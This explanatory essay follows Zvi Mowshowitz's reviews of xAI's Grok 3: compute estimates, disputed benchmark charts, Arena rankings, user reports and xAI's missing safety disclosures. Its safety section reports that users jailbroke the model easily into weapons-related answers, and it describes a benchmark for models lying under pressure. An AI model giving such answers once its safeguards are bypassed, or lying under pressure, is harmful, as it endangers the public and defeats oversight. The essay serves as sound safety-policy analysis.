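# Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Grok 3, February 2025

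## The launch, the reviewer and what he expected

Grok 3 is a large language model, an AI program that learns from vast amounts of text and writes answers to what users type. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched it on 17 February 2025, and Musk promoted it as the smartest model in the world. Zvi Mowshowitz, a New York writer whose newsletter follows AI week by week, published a first review two days later and a second the week after. He judged the model good and better than he had expected, but not the best. He was more critical of xAI, which had released almost nothing about safety and, within days of the launch, had an employee instruct the model to ignore sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump.

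Mowshowitz publishes about five posts a week in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. One is a long numbered issue on the week's AI news, and others each cover a single subject. Much of a typical post consists of quotations, often short messages from the social network X, with his replies in between. He trims and tidies the quotations, usually without marking the changes, and advises readers to check the original where it matters. He admits that he publishes too fast to check every fact and that he often corrects posts after publication.

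### What xAI launched

xAI presented Grok 3 in an hour-long livestream on X, late on a Monday night. There were four models: Grok 3, a smaller and cheaper Grok 3 mini, and a reasoning version of each. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. That written working is its chain of thought, and Grok 3 showed it to users. They turned the reasoning on with a button marked "Think", hence Think mode. In Think mode the model could spend anything from a few seconds to several minutes on a question, according to xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the announcement that the company posted on 19 February. A separate tool, DeepSearch, searched the web and wrote up a report. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists a mode called Big Brain, which resembled Think but used more computation.

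Thurrott, a technology news site, reported that only subscribers to Premium+, X's top tier, would get Grok 3 at launch. The price of that tier was rising to $40 a month, and some features would require a new SuperGrok plan at $30 a month. By 19 February xAI had opened the model to the cheaper Premium tier and was starting to give all other users limited access. Grok 3 did not yet have an API, which would let outside programmers send it requests from their own software, so anyone who wanted to test it had to type questions into a chat window. xAI promised an API "in the coming weeks".

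Grok 3 was also unfinished at launch, and xAI described it as still in training. In *Go Grok Yourself*, his first review, Mowshowitz said he thought Musk had hurried the release to take the top spot on Chatbot Arena before OpenAI could release two stronger models, o3 and GPT-4.5. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of models based on users' blind votes between pairs of answers. Mowshowitz inferred this motive from the timing and had no inside source. GPT-4.5 came out ten days after Grok 3, which fits his explanation.

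His coverage ran for a little over two weeks:

- **19 February, "Go Grok Yourself".** First impressions, mostly other people's, along with the prediction he had written before the launch and a complaint that xAI had published no model card (a developer's document on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards).
- **20 February, AI #104.** The weekly issue held back further feedback on Grok 3 for a single later post.
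- **About 24 February, "Grok Grok".** The second review, and the more important one. Half of it covers what the model was like after some days of use. The other half covers its politics, how easily users could jailbreak it (get it to answer what its training should have made it refuse), and the changes xAI made to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message.
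- **27 February, AI #105.** A settled verdict: Grok 3 was worth using for particular jobs, above all searching X, but a mix of rival products mostly did better.
- **6 March, AI #106.** By this issue GPT-4.5 had taken over as the model of the week.

### The prediction of 16 February

The day before the launch, Mowshowitz wrote a paragraph of his review and locked it so that he could not adjust it to fit the result. Some days earlier, he had asked on X whether Grok 3 would live up to Musk's hype. He presumed it would not. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, said it would. Another commentator, John Pressman, replied that there is a learning curve, which Mowshowitz took to mean that the unimpressive Grok 1 and Grok 2 were a poor guide to Grok 3.

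After the launch, Mowshowitz wrote that Grok 3 had not fully delivered what Musk promised, though he thought nobody should have expected that of Musk. But it had "very clearly" exceeded both his own expectations and the market's, and he raised his opinion of xAI's competence and his expectations for what the company would do next.

The locked paragraph supports the first answer better than the second. In it, Mowshowitz set Musk's hype as the bar, which he believed a Musk product would almost never clear, and he did not estimate how good the model would actually be. He wrote only afterwards that he had expected a model not worth caring about. There is little reason to doubt him, but an advance guess such as "below the top five on Chatbot Arena" could have been checked against the result. He had firmer evidence of the market's expectations from a prediction market where people bet on which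 company would hold the top Arena score, because its prices are a dated record that nobody can revise later.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about the uses of AI, said in a message Mowshowitz quoted that Grok 3 "came in right at expectations", and he saw little reason to change any forecast. He took it as confirmation that computing power still matters and that a company with talent and chips needs no secret ingredient to build a leading model. Mowshowitz disagreed. He had not thought the outcome obvious beforehand and still did not. He wrote in *Go Grok Yourself* that a lot of people seemed to have "retconned their expectations", or revised them after the fact, and now said that a company with that many chips would of course come close to the front. He had even less patience with people who shifted the question to whether Grok 3 was literally the smartest model in the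 world, or who complained that it was not yet AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across the board).

The charge is plausible, but Mowshowitz named nobody who had forecast a weak model and later claimed to have foreseen a strong one. The betting prices show that bettors as a group were surprised, but not what Mollick had thought. There had also been public grounds for expecting a strong model. Before the launch, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reported Musk's statement that pretraining had finished, with ten times the computation of Grok 2. Someone who expected more computation to produce a better model could have forecast roughly what happened. Mowshowitz relied on xAI's record and gave the extra computation less weight than it turned out to deserve.

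Matt Garcia, another person quoted in the review, blamed Musk for the indifferent response to the model. Garcia argued that if Musk had promised nothing, Grok 3 might have been a surprise hit like R1, the cheap reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January. Mowshowitz called that a reasonable way of looking at it.

### What the computation bought

He praised xAI for showing that it could execute at scale, but thought it probably wasn't doing much special beyond that. In "Grok Grok" he argued that Grok 3 was only about as strong as existing models, even though its training run was about ten times larger than the next largest and xAI could draw on everything the field had learned in the meantime. He found this deeply disappointing in important respects. He concluded that xAI was making up for weaker training skill with brute force, which would become very expensive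 if it had to keep doing so. In AI #105 he added that DeepSeek was far better than xAI at getting results from a given amount of computation, and that xAI's strategy was not to care about this.

The argument depends on how large Grok 3's training run was, and the figures for that are less certain than they appear. Researchers measure training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or "compute". xAI wrote that it had trained Grok 3 with "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models". A commenter under Mowshowitz's first review on the forum LessWrong called that sentence highly misleading, because the livestream had compared Grok 3 with xAI's own Grok 2. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) supports this, reporting that the researchers on the livestream spoke of 10 to 15 times the compute of Grok 2. The commenter estimated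 that Grok 3 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly three times as many as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time.

Another comment on the forum gives the reasoning behind such a number. xAI trained Grok 3 on about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and in practice a training run gets perhaps 40% of that. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

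100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

The research group Epoch AI gave a higher estimate, 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, in *Compute-intensive models*, its public table of large training runs. Both estimates put Grok 2 at about 3 × 10²⁵. They differ mostly because the commenter multiplied that figure by ten and Epoch AI by about fifteen, the two ends of the range xAI gave. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok 3 is the first model in the group's data above 10²⁶ operations.

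| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (operations) | Grok 3 as a multiple | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1 | Confident |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 9 | Speculative |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12 | Speculative |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 13 | Speculative |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 14 | Likely |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 16 | Confident |

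On these numbers, Mowshowitz's gap of an order of magnitude is about right, and so is xAI's sentence, though more or less by luck of phrasing. But Epoch AI inferred the compute of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their benchmark scores, so its estimates cannot serve as evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic got better scores out of less compute. The LessWrong commenter, who worked from what was known about OpenAI's chips, put GPT-4o at about 10²⁶ operations, which would reduce Grok 3's lead over it from twelvefold to threefold. The forum comments also include a guess that Google may have used 6 to 9 × 10²⁶ operations on Gemini 2.0, in which case Grok 3 was not the largest run.

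Training cost is a better comparison. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, a figure not derived from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI later estimated the cost of Grok 4, the successor model, it assumed that renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour. At that rate, three months on 100,000 chips would cost about $430 million, perhaps ten times what Anthropic spent on a model that many users still preferred. This arithmetic is rough, but it supports Mowshowitz's main point that xAI paid far more for a similar result.

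His case was weaker on the cost of running the finished model. In *Go Grok Yourself* he passed on an estimate that serving Grok 3 would cost at least five times as much as serving Claude Sonnet, though he acknowledged that outsiders could not know. When xAI opened its API, it charged $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output, the same as Anthropic charged for Sonnet. These prices do not support the estimate, but they do not refute it either, because a company can sell below cost.

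Others were struck by xAI's speed. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access, spent about two hours with Grok 3 and placed Think mode near OpenAI's strongest models. Simon Willison, in *Andrej Karpathy's initial impressions of Grok 3* (2025), called Karpathy's review the most detailed analysis he had seen. Karpathy found the result "quite incredible" for a team that had started from scratch about a year earlier, and called the timescale unprecedented. The team had started earlier than that, since xAI released Grok 1 in November 2023. In Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert counted about 19 months from xAI's incorporation, and he too thought Grok 3 a huge technical achievement. But he also wrote that all the available evidence indicated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained models more efficiently than xAI. His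 view is close to Mowshowitz's, though warmer in tone.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Grok 3* disagrees with Mowshowitz, presenting the model as a win for the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that methods which use more computation tend to beat hand-crafted ones in the long run. On this view, a company that has the chips should use them before it adjusts anything else, and xAI showed good judgement in relying on brute force. Mowshowitz invoked the same lesson and accepted that brute force can achieve a lot, but he questioned what xAI would do once its rivals had clusters of the same size, which he expected soon.

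Some of what Mowshowitz attributed to a lack of training skill may have been due to the rush to launch. The LessWrong commenter estimated that xAI had perhaps a month for post-training before it put a version on Chatbot Arena, and found that the model felt smart but was slow to grasp what a user meant.

xAI used even more computation to train Grok 4, which followed in July 2025. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements the other companies had made, as Mowshowitz had suspected of Grok 3.

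## Reading the benchmark scores, the Arena ranking and the user reports

xAI released few test results with Grok 3. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects counted four evaluations in the launch material, where rivals such as DeepSeek typically published 10 to 20, and he thought it very likely that Grok 3 did not beat its peers in every category. Mowshowitz took it for granted that xAI had selected the tests. Everyone else had to make do with these scores, the Chatbot Arena ranking and reports from people who had typed questions into a chat window.

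### xAI's own scores

Three tests carried most of the weight. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that a web search does little to answer, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. With reasoning turned off, Grok 3 led on all three in the table that xAI published, which also included tests of general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and short factual questions (SimpleQA):

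| Test | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.2% | – | 39.2% | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| GPQA | 75.4% | 64.7% | 59.1% | 53.6% | 65.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.0% | 36.0% | 33.1% | 32.3% | 40.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.9% | 79.1% | 75.9% | 72.6% | 78.0% |
| SimpleQA | 43.6% | 44.3% | 24.9% | 38.2% | 28.4% |

The lead is large in mathematics, science and code. It almost disappears on general knowledge, and Gemini was slightly ahead on the factual questions.

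The dispute was over Think mode. xAI wrote that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, an exam then only a week old, 84.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on LiveCodeBench. The AIME figure is a cons@64 ("consensus at 64") score, which means the model attempts each question 64 times and its most common answer is graded. xAI gave single-attempt scores for Think mode only in the bar charts, where a light-blue section at the top of Grok's bars showed how much the extra attempts had added.

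Voting can add a great deal. Suppose a model gets a question right on 40% of its attempts and its errors are scattered. Out of 64 attempts, about 26 will give the right number. The other 38 will be spread over many wrong numbers, none of which is likely to turn up more than a handful of times, so the right answer wins almost every vote. A question worth 0.4 points on average in single attempts is then worth nearly a full point. (If the errors all fell on the same wrong number, it would win by 38 to 26, and voting would lower the score.)

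Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* sets out the AIME 2025 scores on both bases. The rival that mattered was o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model at its highest effort setting:

| AIME 2025 | One attempt | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not in xAI's chart |

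Compared on the same basis, OpenAI's model scored about nine points higher than Grok 3, although xAI's chart made Grok 3 look ahead. The gap amounts to three questions at most, since the year's two exam papers contain 30 questions in total.

The choice of score also changed the order of xAI's own models. In *Grok-3 (codename “chocolate”) is now #1 in Chatbot Arena*, Pankaj Singh (2025) repeated the claim that the full model had done better than the mini on this fresh exam, as a sign that it coped better with unfamiliar problems. The full model did have the higher cons@64 score, but the mini was ahead by almost five points on single attempts.

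In his second review, Mowshowitz wrote that xAI was "more or less cheating" in these charts, because the light-blue area was not a fair comparison with the other models. He added that xAI was not lying, which seems right, since it showed both scores, but readers had to know what the shading meant. Lambert, who trains models, asked the day after the launch what the shaded regions showed.

On 20 February Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, accused the Grok team of cheating and wrote that o3-mini was better in every evaluation, though he called Grok 3 "genuinely a decent model". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used." By the weekend of 22 February the press had reported the exchange, and LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reprinted the posts.

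Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had published charts with the same kind of shading. But as Data Phoenix points out, OpenAI used it to show that its newer model, o3-mini-high, beat the older o1 with one attempt even when o1 had 64. xAI instead gave the extra attempts to the model it was promoting.

Teortaxes, who had expected Grok 3 to live up to the hype, made the best argument on xAI's side. He had drawn one of the circulating plots and thought Grok looked good in it. He also thought the computation behind o3-mini-high's supposedly single attempt deserved more scrutiny. A reasoning model can write a short or very long chain of thought, and either counts as one attempt. Without knowing how much computation each model used, nobody could say which was better for the same amount.

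Outsiders could run their own tests once xAI opened its API in April 2025. Epoch AI lists an xAI model dated 9 April, evidently Grok 3 without reasoning, at 68% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of that test, whereas xAI had reported 75.4%. Differences in prompt wording can account for some of the gap, but the lower figure would leave Grok 3 only three points above the score xAI gave for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Epoch AI's mock AIME, the model got 56%, in line with what xAI had claimed for the real exam.

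Grok 3 mini, in a version dated June 2025, did better than the larger Grok 3 on most of Epoch AI's tests, with 76% on GPQA Diamond and 78% on the mock AIME. The larger model scored slightly higher on Aider Polyglot, a test of editing code, with 53% to the mini's 49%. Nobody seems to have been able to test the full model in Think mode independently. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, lists that version as "Not available" and shows no results for it, so xAI is still the main source for the disputed scores.

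### The Arena ranking

Chatbot Arena was harder for xAI to skew in its own favour. A visitor to the site types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models chosen by the site, then votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes, blind voting prevents people from judging a model by its reputation, which is especially useful for a model from Elon Musk's company.

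The scores come from a statistical model that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the site's founding paper, describe. Each language model gets a rating R, and the ratings are the numbers that best fit all the votes. On the published scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

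xAI had entered an early version of Grok 3 under the code name "chocolate". At launch it was first in every category, with a score of 1402 from 7,829 votes, according to Pankaj Singh, and it was the first model to pass 1400. The margin of error was about seven points either way. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was second with 1385, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o had 1377.

Under the Arena's rating formula, Grok 3's 25-point lead over ChatGPT-4o means it would win about 53.6% of decided votes between them, and its 17-point lead over Gemini means about 52.4%. Lambert put a 20-point lead at "something like 51%", which is a little low, but he was right that ranking first by such a margin does not make a model much more intelligent. He also noted that Gemini 2.0 Pro had topped every category only a few weeks earlier.

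In *Go Grok Yourself* Mowshowitz wrote that the Arena could still help but had obvious issues. He doubted that anyone thought the coding or overall rankings made much sense in detail, but he thought they did tell you important things. He gave no example, but Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) contains a good one. It reproduces the ranking from early March, in which o3-mini-high, which had beaten Grok 3 on the AIME, has 1329 points and stands just below Gemma 3, a much smaller model that Google gives away. Voters choose the answer they like better, and on everyday prompts their preference often has little to do with how well a model solves hard problems. Lambert added that the Arena is known to favour models that seldom refuse a request. He expected this to help xAI, which wanted an outspoken model, and thought it had hurt Claude.

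Mowshowitz also assessed bets on which company would lead the Arena at the end of February. On 19 February a prediction market priced Google's chance at 1.3%, which he thought was "way cheap" because an improved Gemini could plausibly overtake Grok. He wrote that he would have bought some if he had had the money handy. He thought Anthropic was too expensive at 4%, since Claude did poorly on the Arena whatever its quality.

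The Google bet would have lost. Data Phoenix found Grok 3 still on top a week after the launch. In the early March table, a Grok 3 version dated 24 February has 1412 points, OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 has 1411, and Google's best model has 1384. One lost bet at those odds is weak evidence of whether the price was too low, because a bet with a 5% chance of winning loses 19 times in 20. Mowshowitz did better on Anthropic, which released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February and had no model in the table's first thirteen places. The later Grok 3 version's slightly higher score also settles a doubt about the launch score, which belonged to an early version that the public could not use by name.

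*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, made a more serious criticism of the Arena. It analysed two million of the site's votes on 243 models and found that the site had let a few companies privately test many variants and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Some of the gain from picking the best score is luck, because every score has a margin of error and the highest of many tends to be too high. The rest comes from real differences in how well each variant suits the voters. In a simulation, picking the best of ten variants added about 100 points, several times Grok 3's lead.

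This weakens the ranking as a whole more than it weakens Grok 3's place in it. Singh and colleagues name Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon as the main users of private testing, and three of those were the companies xAI had to beat. But they also list xAI among the developers whose models the site showed to voters unusually often, with a sampling rate of about 17% for the early Grok 3. Being shown more often does not raise a model's score by itself, but it gives the developer more data on what voters like. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena and a grievance about how seldom they appeared.

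### What users reported

Karpathy ran about twenty prompts in his two hours with Grok 3, and in Think mode it did well on most of the hard ones. It passed his question about the board game Settlers of Catan and solved several tic-tac-toe positions. When he asked it to invent three tricky positions, it produced nonsense, as had OpenAI's o1-pro, which came with a $200 monthly subscription. It also failed to decode a message hidden in the invisible characters attached to an emoji, even with a strong hint.

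In the most telling test, Karpathy uploaded the paper on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and asked how many arithmetic operations its training had taken. The paper does not give the amount of training text in tokens, so it has to be estimated. The 40 gigabytes of text is about 10 billion tokens, and ten passes over it make 100 billion. At six operations per token for each of the model's 1.5 billion parameters, the total is about 10²¹. Grok 3 answered correctly in Think mode. Without Think it failed, and so did GPT-4o and o1-pro.

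Karpathy liked that Grok 3 would attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, when several other models just replied that it was a great unsolved problem. He stopped it after a while because he "felt a bit bad for it". Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which check proofs by computer, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

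Most of the failures were in ordinary use. Without Think, Grok 3 miscounted the letters in "LOLLAPALOOZA" and gave 9.11 as greater than 9.9. Turning Think on corrected both errors. Its jokes were no better than other models', and it answered a moral dilemma with a page-long refusal to take a position. DeepSearch handled four of Karpathy's six research questions, but it sometimes cited nonexistent URLs, and he ranked it below OpenAI's equivalent. He also marked Grok 3 down for its drawings of a pelican on a bicycle, a test Simon Willison had invented. Willison found the same pelicans "pretty good", though he slightly preferred Claude's.

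Overall he placed Grok 3 with Think slightly above DeepSeek's R1. He warned that models can answer differently each time and that proper evaluations were still to come.

Other users disagreed widely with one another. Victor Taelin, the model's biggest fan in Mowshowitz's selection, called it "the new king" and "scary smart", and challenged doubters to name another model that could solve a particular problem of his. Kaden Bilyeu found it hopeless at everything he tried, but he did not have access to Think mode. Think mode changed Karpathy's results so much that Taelin's and Bilyeu's reports are hardly comparable.

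The pseudonymous developer xjdr thought Grok 3 was of frontier quality and much better than he had expected, but no better than R1 or o1-pro for most of his work. He found it bland, too inclined to present both sides when he wanted an answer, and short on technical explanation. Roy Watts asked DeepSearch and the research tools from OpenAI and Perplexity to list health technology events in New York in March. DeepSearch went through about 110 sources but missed most of the events the other two had found, and came last.

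Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, did not consider Grok 3 a major leap and said it had not solved the problem of made-up facts. He concluded that scaling up pretraining alone had failed to produce AGI. Marcus thought his view fitted well with Karpathy's. Mowshowitz agreed that the two views were technically compatible but remarked on how different they felt. Marcus and Karpathy both thought Grok 3 was about level with the leading models. Karpathy was impressed by how quickly xAI had caught up, while Marcus focused on the lack of progress beyond that level.

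Mowshowitz also polled his followers on X. In the first poll, on 19 February, the great majority had not used Grok 3, and those with an opinion placed it mildly below the best available. When he repeated the poll some days later, almost twice as many had tried it, and the assessment had not changed. His followers are not typical users, but many of them pay for several rival products and could compare, and the consistency between the polls gives the result some weight. Mowshowitz also asked Grok 3 what people on X thought of it. Its summary was harsher than the polls, ranking it below o1-pro and, in most practical uses, below GPT-4o. He was pleased by the candour but thought the summary undersold the model.

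### From default model to occasional tool

After the first review, Mowshowitz made Grok 3 his default model as a trial. He reported the result cautiously in the second review, because he had mostly used it without Think and had done no coding. He found the answers long and called a lot of the text "slop", but it was organised well enough for him to pick out the parts he wanted. He got less from the visible chain of thought than from R1's because it scrolled past too fast. Still, he expected to keep using Grok 3 for a substantial share of his questions "until the next major release".

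That release came almost at once. By 27 February Claude 3.7 Sonnet was his first choice for questions that needed neither long reasoning nor the web, and he recommended Grok 3 mainly for searching X. In AI #106, on 6 March, he wrote that his daily mix was OpenAI's Deep Research, Perplexity, GPT-4.5 and Claude, with occasional use of Grok 3 for live access to X. In the same post he wrote that he had "basically stopped using Grok". Grok 3 had been roughly level with its rivals for about a week before two of them improved, and nothing he reported suggests that it had got worse.

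He wrote that line in reply to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and had made Grok 3 his new favourite. Thompson called it the first model of a third generation, after the one that began with GPT-4, and wanted to name the new generation after it. He thought the underlying model was better than its rivals. But he found the post-training (the training that shapes how a model answers) lacking, so using it felt like reading "the distilled internet".

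Mowshowitz agreed that Grok 3 was fast. He was not keen on a distilled internet that was also wordy, and he did not think xAI had earned the right to name a generation by using more computation to get similar results. The two were using different measures. Grok 3 does have a claim to have come first by size of training run. But most users would mean by a new generation that they could do more with the model, and the scores and reports from those weeks support Mowshowitz's view on that measure. In June 2025 Thompson introduced an item on xAI's fundraising by remarking that everyone wants the company to exist, "but is anyone actually using it?"

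## Checking what xAI disclosed about safety

The benchmarks, votes and user reports covered how useful Grok 3 was, not whether it could help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network. A reader who wants to know that about a new model should look first for a model card. The card should report tests for dangerous capabilities and name who ran them, because a company has an interest in its own model passing. The company should also state that it followed its risk management framework, which is its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does if it finds them.

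On 19 February Mowshowitz wrote in *Go Grok Yourself* that there was no model card and, at the time of writing, not even a blog post. He wrote "Who knows!" about who had tested the model and for what. He knew that xAI had a framework but had seen no explicit statement that the company had followed it. When the blog post appeared, it included benchmark charts, which he objected to, but nothing on the risks, and he wrote in *Grok Grok* that "on safety we are totally in the dark".

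xAI itself later supplied part of the answer about testers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked companies whether they had commissioned independent organisations to test their model for dangerous capabilities before release. xAI answered no, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). The published answer does not name the model, but the institute stopped gathering evidence on 24 June 2025, before Grok 4 came out, so it almost certainly concerns Grok 3. It leaves open whether xAI ran tests of its own.

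### The draft framework

In May 2024, xAI signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which obliged it to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris. xAI dated its draft framework 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened and a week before it launched Grok 3.

The draft covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use, xAI concentrated on requests that carried a real risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It listed the benchmarks it might use and a limit for each, above which it would not consider Grok's safeguards adequate. The limits were placeholders, written as "X%" with an example beside them:

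| Benchmark | Subject | Example limit for Grok | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Practical virology | 15% | Expert virologists 22.1%, best language model 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous knowledge in biology | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing laboratory protocols | 50% | Human experts 79% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 20% | Average expert 38.4% |
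| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 30% | Best model 35% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous knowledge in cybersecurity | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% |

Existing models had already exceeded four of these limits, so a new and stronger model could probably stay under them only by refusing to answer the questions. A low score would show that the model refuses plain requests, which is worth knowing, but it would show little about what the model knows or what a determined user could get out of it.

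xAI's proposals for addressing loss of control included a benchmark called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI's example limit was lying in fewer than 50% of cases. The company admitted that its plans in this area were "not yet fully developed".

Mowshowitz reviewed the draft that week in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. He gave xAI credit for naming its benchmarks and for that admission, though he misquoted it as saying that xAI intended to "remove" its plans rather than improve them. He thought the tests might be too easy and that xAI relied on them too heavily. He sensed that xAI was trying, but did not think Meta was. He also complained, wrongly, that xAI had not mentioned red teaming, the practice of attacking a model's safeguards to find weak points. xAI had promised to use both internal and external red teams.

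Mowshowitz also missed a more important sentence, in which xAI wrote that it expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development". Grok 3 was already in training, so the draft did not cover it, and xAI could not have made the statement he looked for on 19 February. xAI had not broken its own rules, but only because it had released its largest model under no published safety policy.

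### OpenAI's late card and the "beta" label

Mowshowitz called xAI's silence "not far from the standard set by OpenAI". OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) records that the company launched Deep Research on 2 February for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. It ran on o3, a stronger model than any OpenAI had released until then, and came without a system card, OpenAI's name for a model card.

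Mowshowitz asked OpenAI why it had not published a card. The company told him that it had tested an early version of o3 under its own framework and rated the risk as medium. It did not think a release to Pro users alone triggered its duty to disclose, and said it would publish a card when it extended the tool to the cheaper Plus plan. Mowshowitz replied in *We're in Deep Research* that anybody could pay the $200 a month for Pro, and that the omission went against the spirit of the Seoul commitments. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, approved of gradual release but added that this did not mean "anything goes as long as it's 200/month".

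OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February, 23 days after deep research launched. It describes work with external red teams and rates the model medium risk in each of four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, persuasion and the ability to act on its own. Mowshowitz accepted the rating and repeated that Pro users should have had the card from the start.

Comparing xAI with OpenAI makes xAI look better than it should. OpenAI had run tests, gave the result to a blogger who asked, and published the details within a month. xAI did none of this publicly. Its release also didn't stay limited for long, since xAI began admitting free users within two days. Even under OpenAI's lenient rule, xAI owed its users a card by about 20 February.

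OpenAI kept making exceptions for its most expensive tier. According to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for GPT-5 Pro because it considered the ordinary version's results "strong proxies". Brundage had objected to a similar gap with o3-pro, arguing that a company should just say so if it decides a full assessment is not worth the effort.

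xAI could plead that Grok 3 was a beta. A card describes a fixed model, and this one was still in training, so any test results might soon have been out of date. But the label did not change what a user could ask of the model, and a company can date a card and revise it later. OpenAI had managed to test an early version of o3. The excuse also ran out in April, when xAI began to sell access to Grok 3 through its API and still published no card.

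### Weak safeguards in a closed model

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous user who jailbreaks new models and publishes the results, soon reported that Grok 3's protections failed on his first attempt and that it gave weapons-related answers. Other users did the same without any particular skill. Mowshowitz concluded that the model would explain almost anything "on the slightest provocation". However, xAI's draft framework had said, in the present tense, that the company trained Grok to "robustly refuse" requests for help with highly injurious misuse.

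A jailbreak shows that a model will answer, but not that the answer is correct or would give an attacker anything new. Mowshowitz acknowledged this with the qualifier "assuming it knows how". Dangerous-capability tests are meant to settle that question. Without them, outsiders could see that the safeguards were weak but not how much this mattered.

Mowshowitz took some comfort from Grok 3 being a closed model that ran only on xAI's own computers. xAI could patch a weakness as soon as it heard of one and, in a real emergency, withdraw the model altogether. The developer of an open model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Mowshowitz credited xAI with patching some of the holes, and hoped that nobody would do real damage in the short time before it closed the rest. The ability to patch or withdraw a model is a fair argument for keeping it closed, but the argument depends on the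 company hearing about a jailbreak before someone quietly uses it, and a patch can't undo answers the model has already given.

Some users on X were unconcerned or even pleased, and a common reply was that such information would spread anyway. Mowshowitz found this attitude alarming but did not argue with it at length. xAI adopted a milder version of the argument in a revised draft dated 20 February, three days after the launch, adding that Grok could answer dangerous requests if the information was "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search". It is unknown whether the jailbreaks prompted the change.

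The exemption is sensible for a fact in any textbook. The reply is weak as a general defence, because a model can gather scattered facts, answer follow-up questions and help when something goes wrong, while a search engine does much less of this. xAI had conceded this in both drafts, writing that advanced models without safeguards "could lower the barrier to entry" for such weapons.

### From the missed deadline to the first model card

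xAI had promised an updated framework within three months, which meant by 10 May 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that none had appeared, and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported the lapse for TechCrunch on 13 May. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), a panel of outside experts gave xAI a D overall and an F for risk assessment. Of the seven companies in the index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

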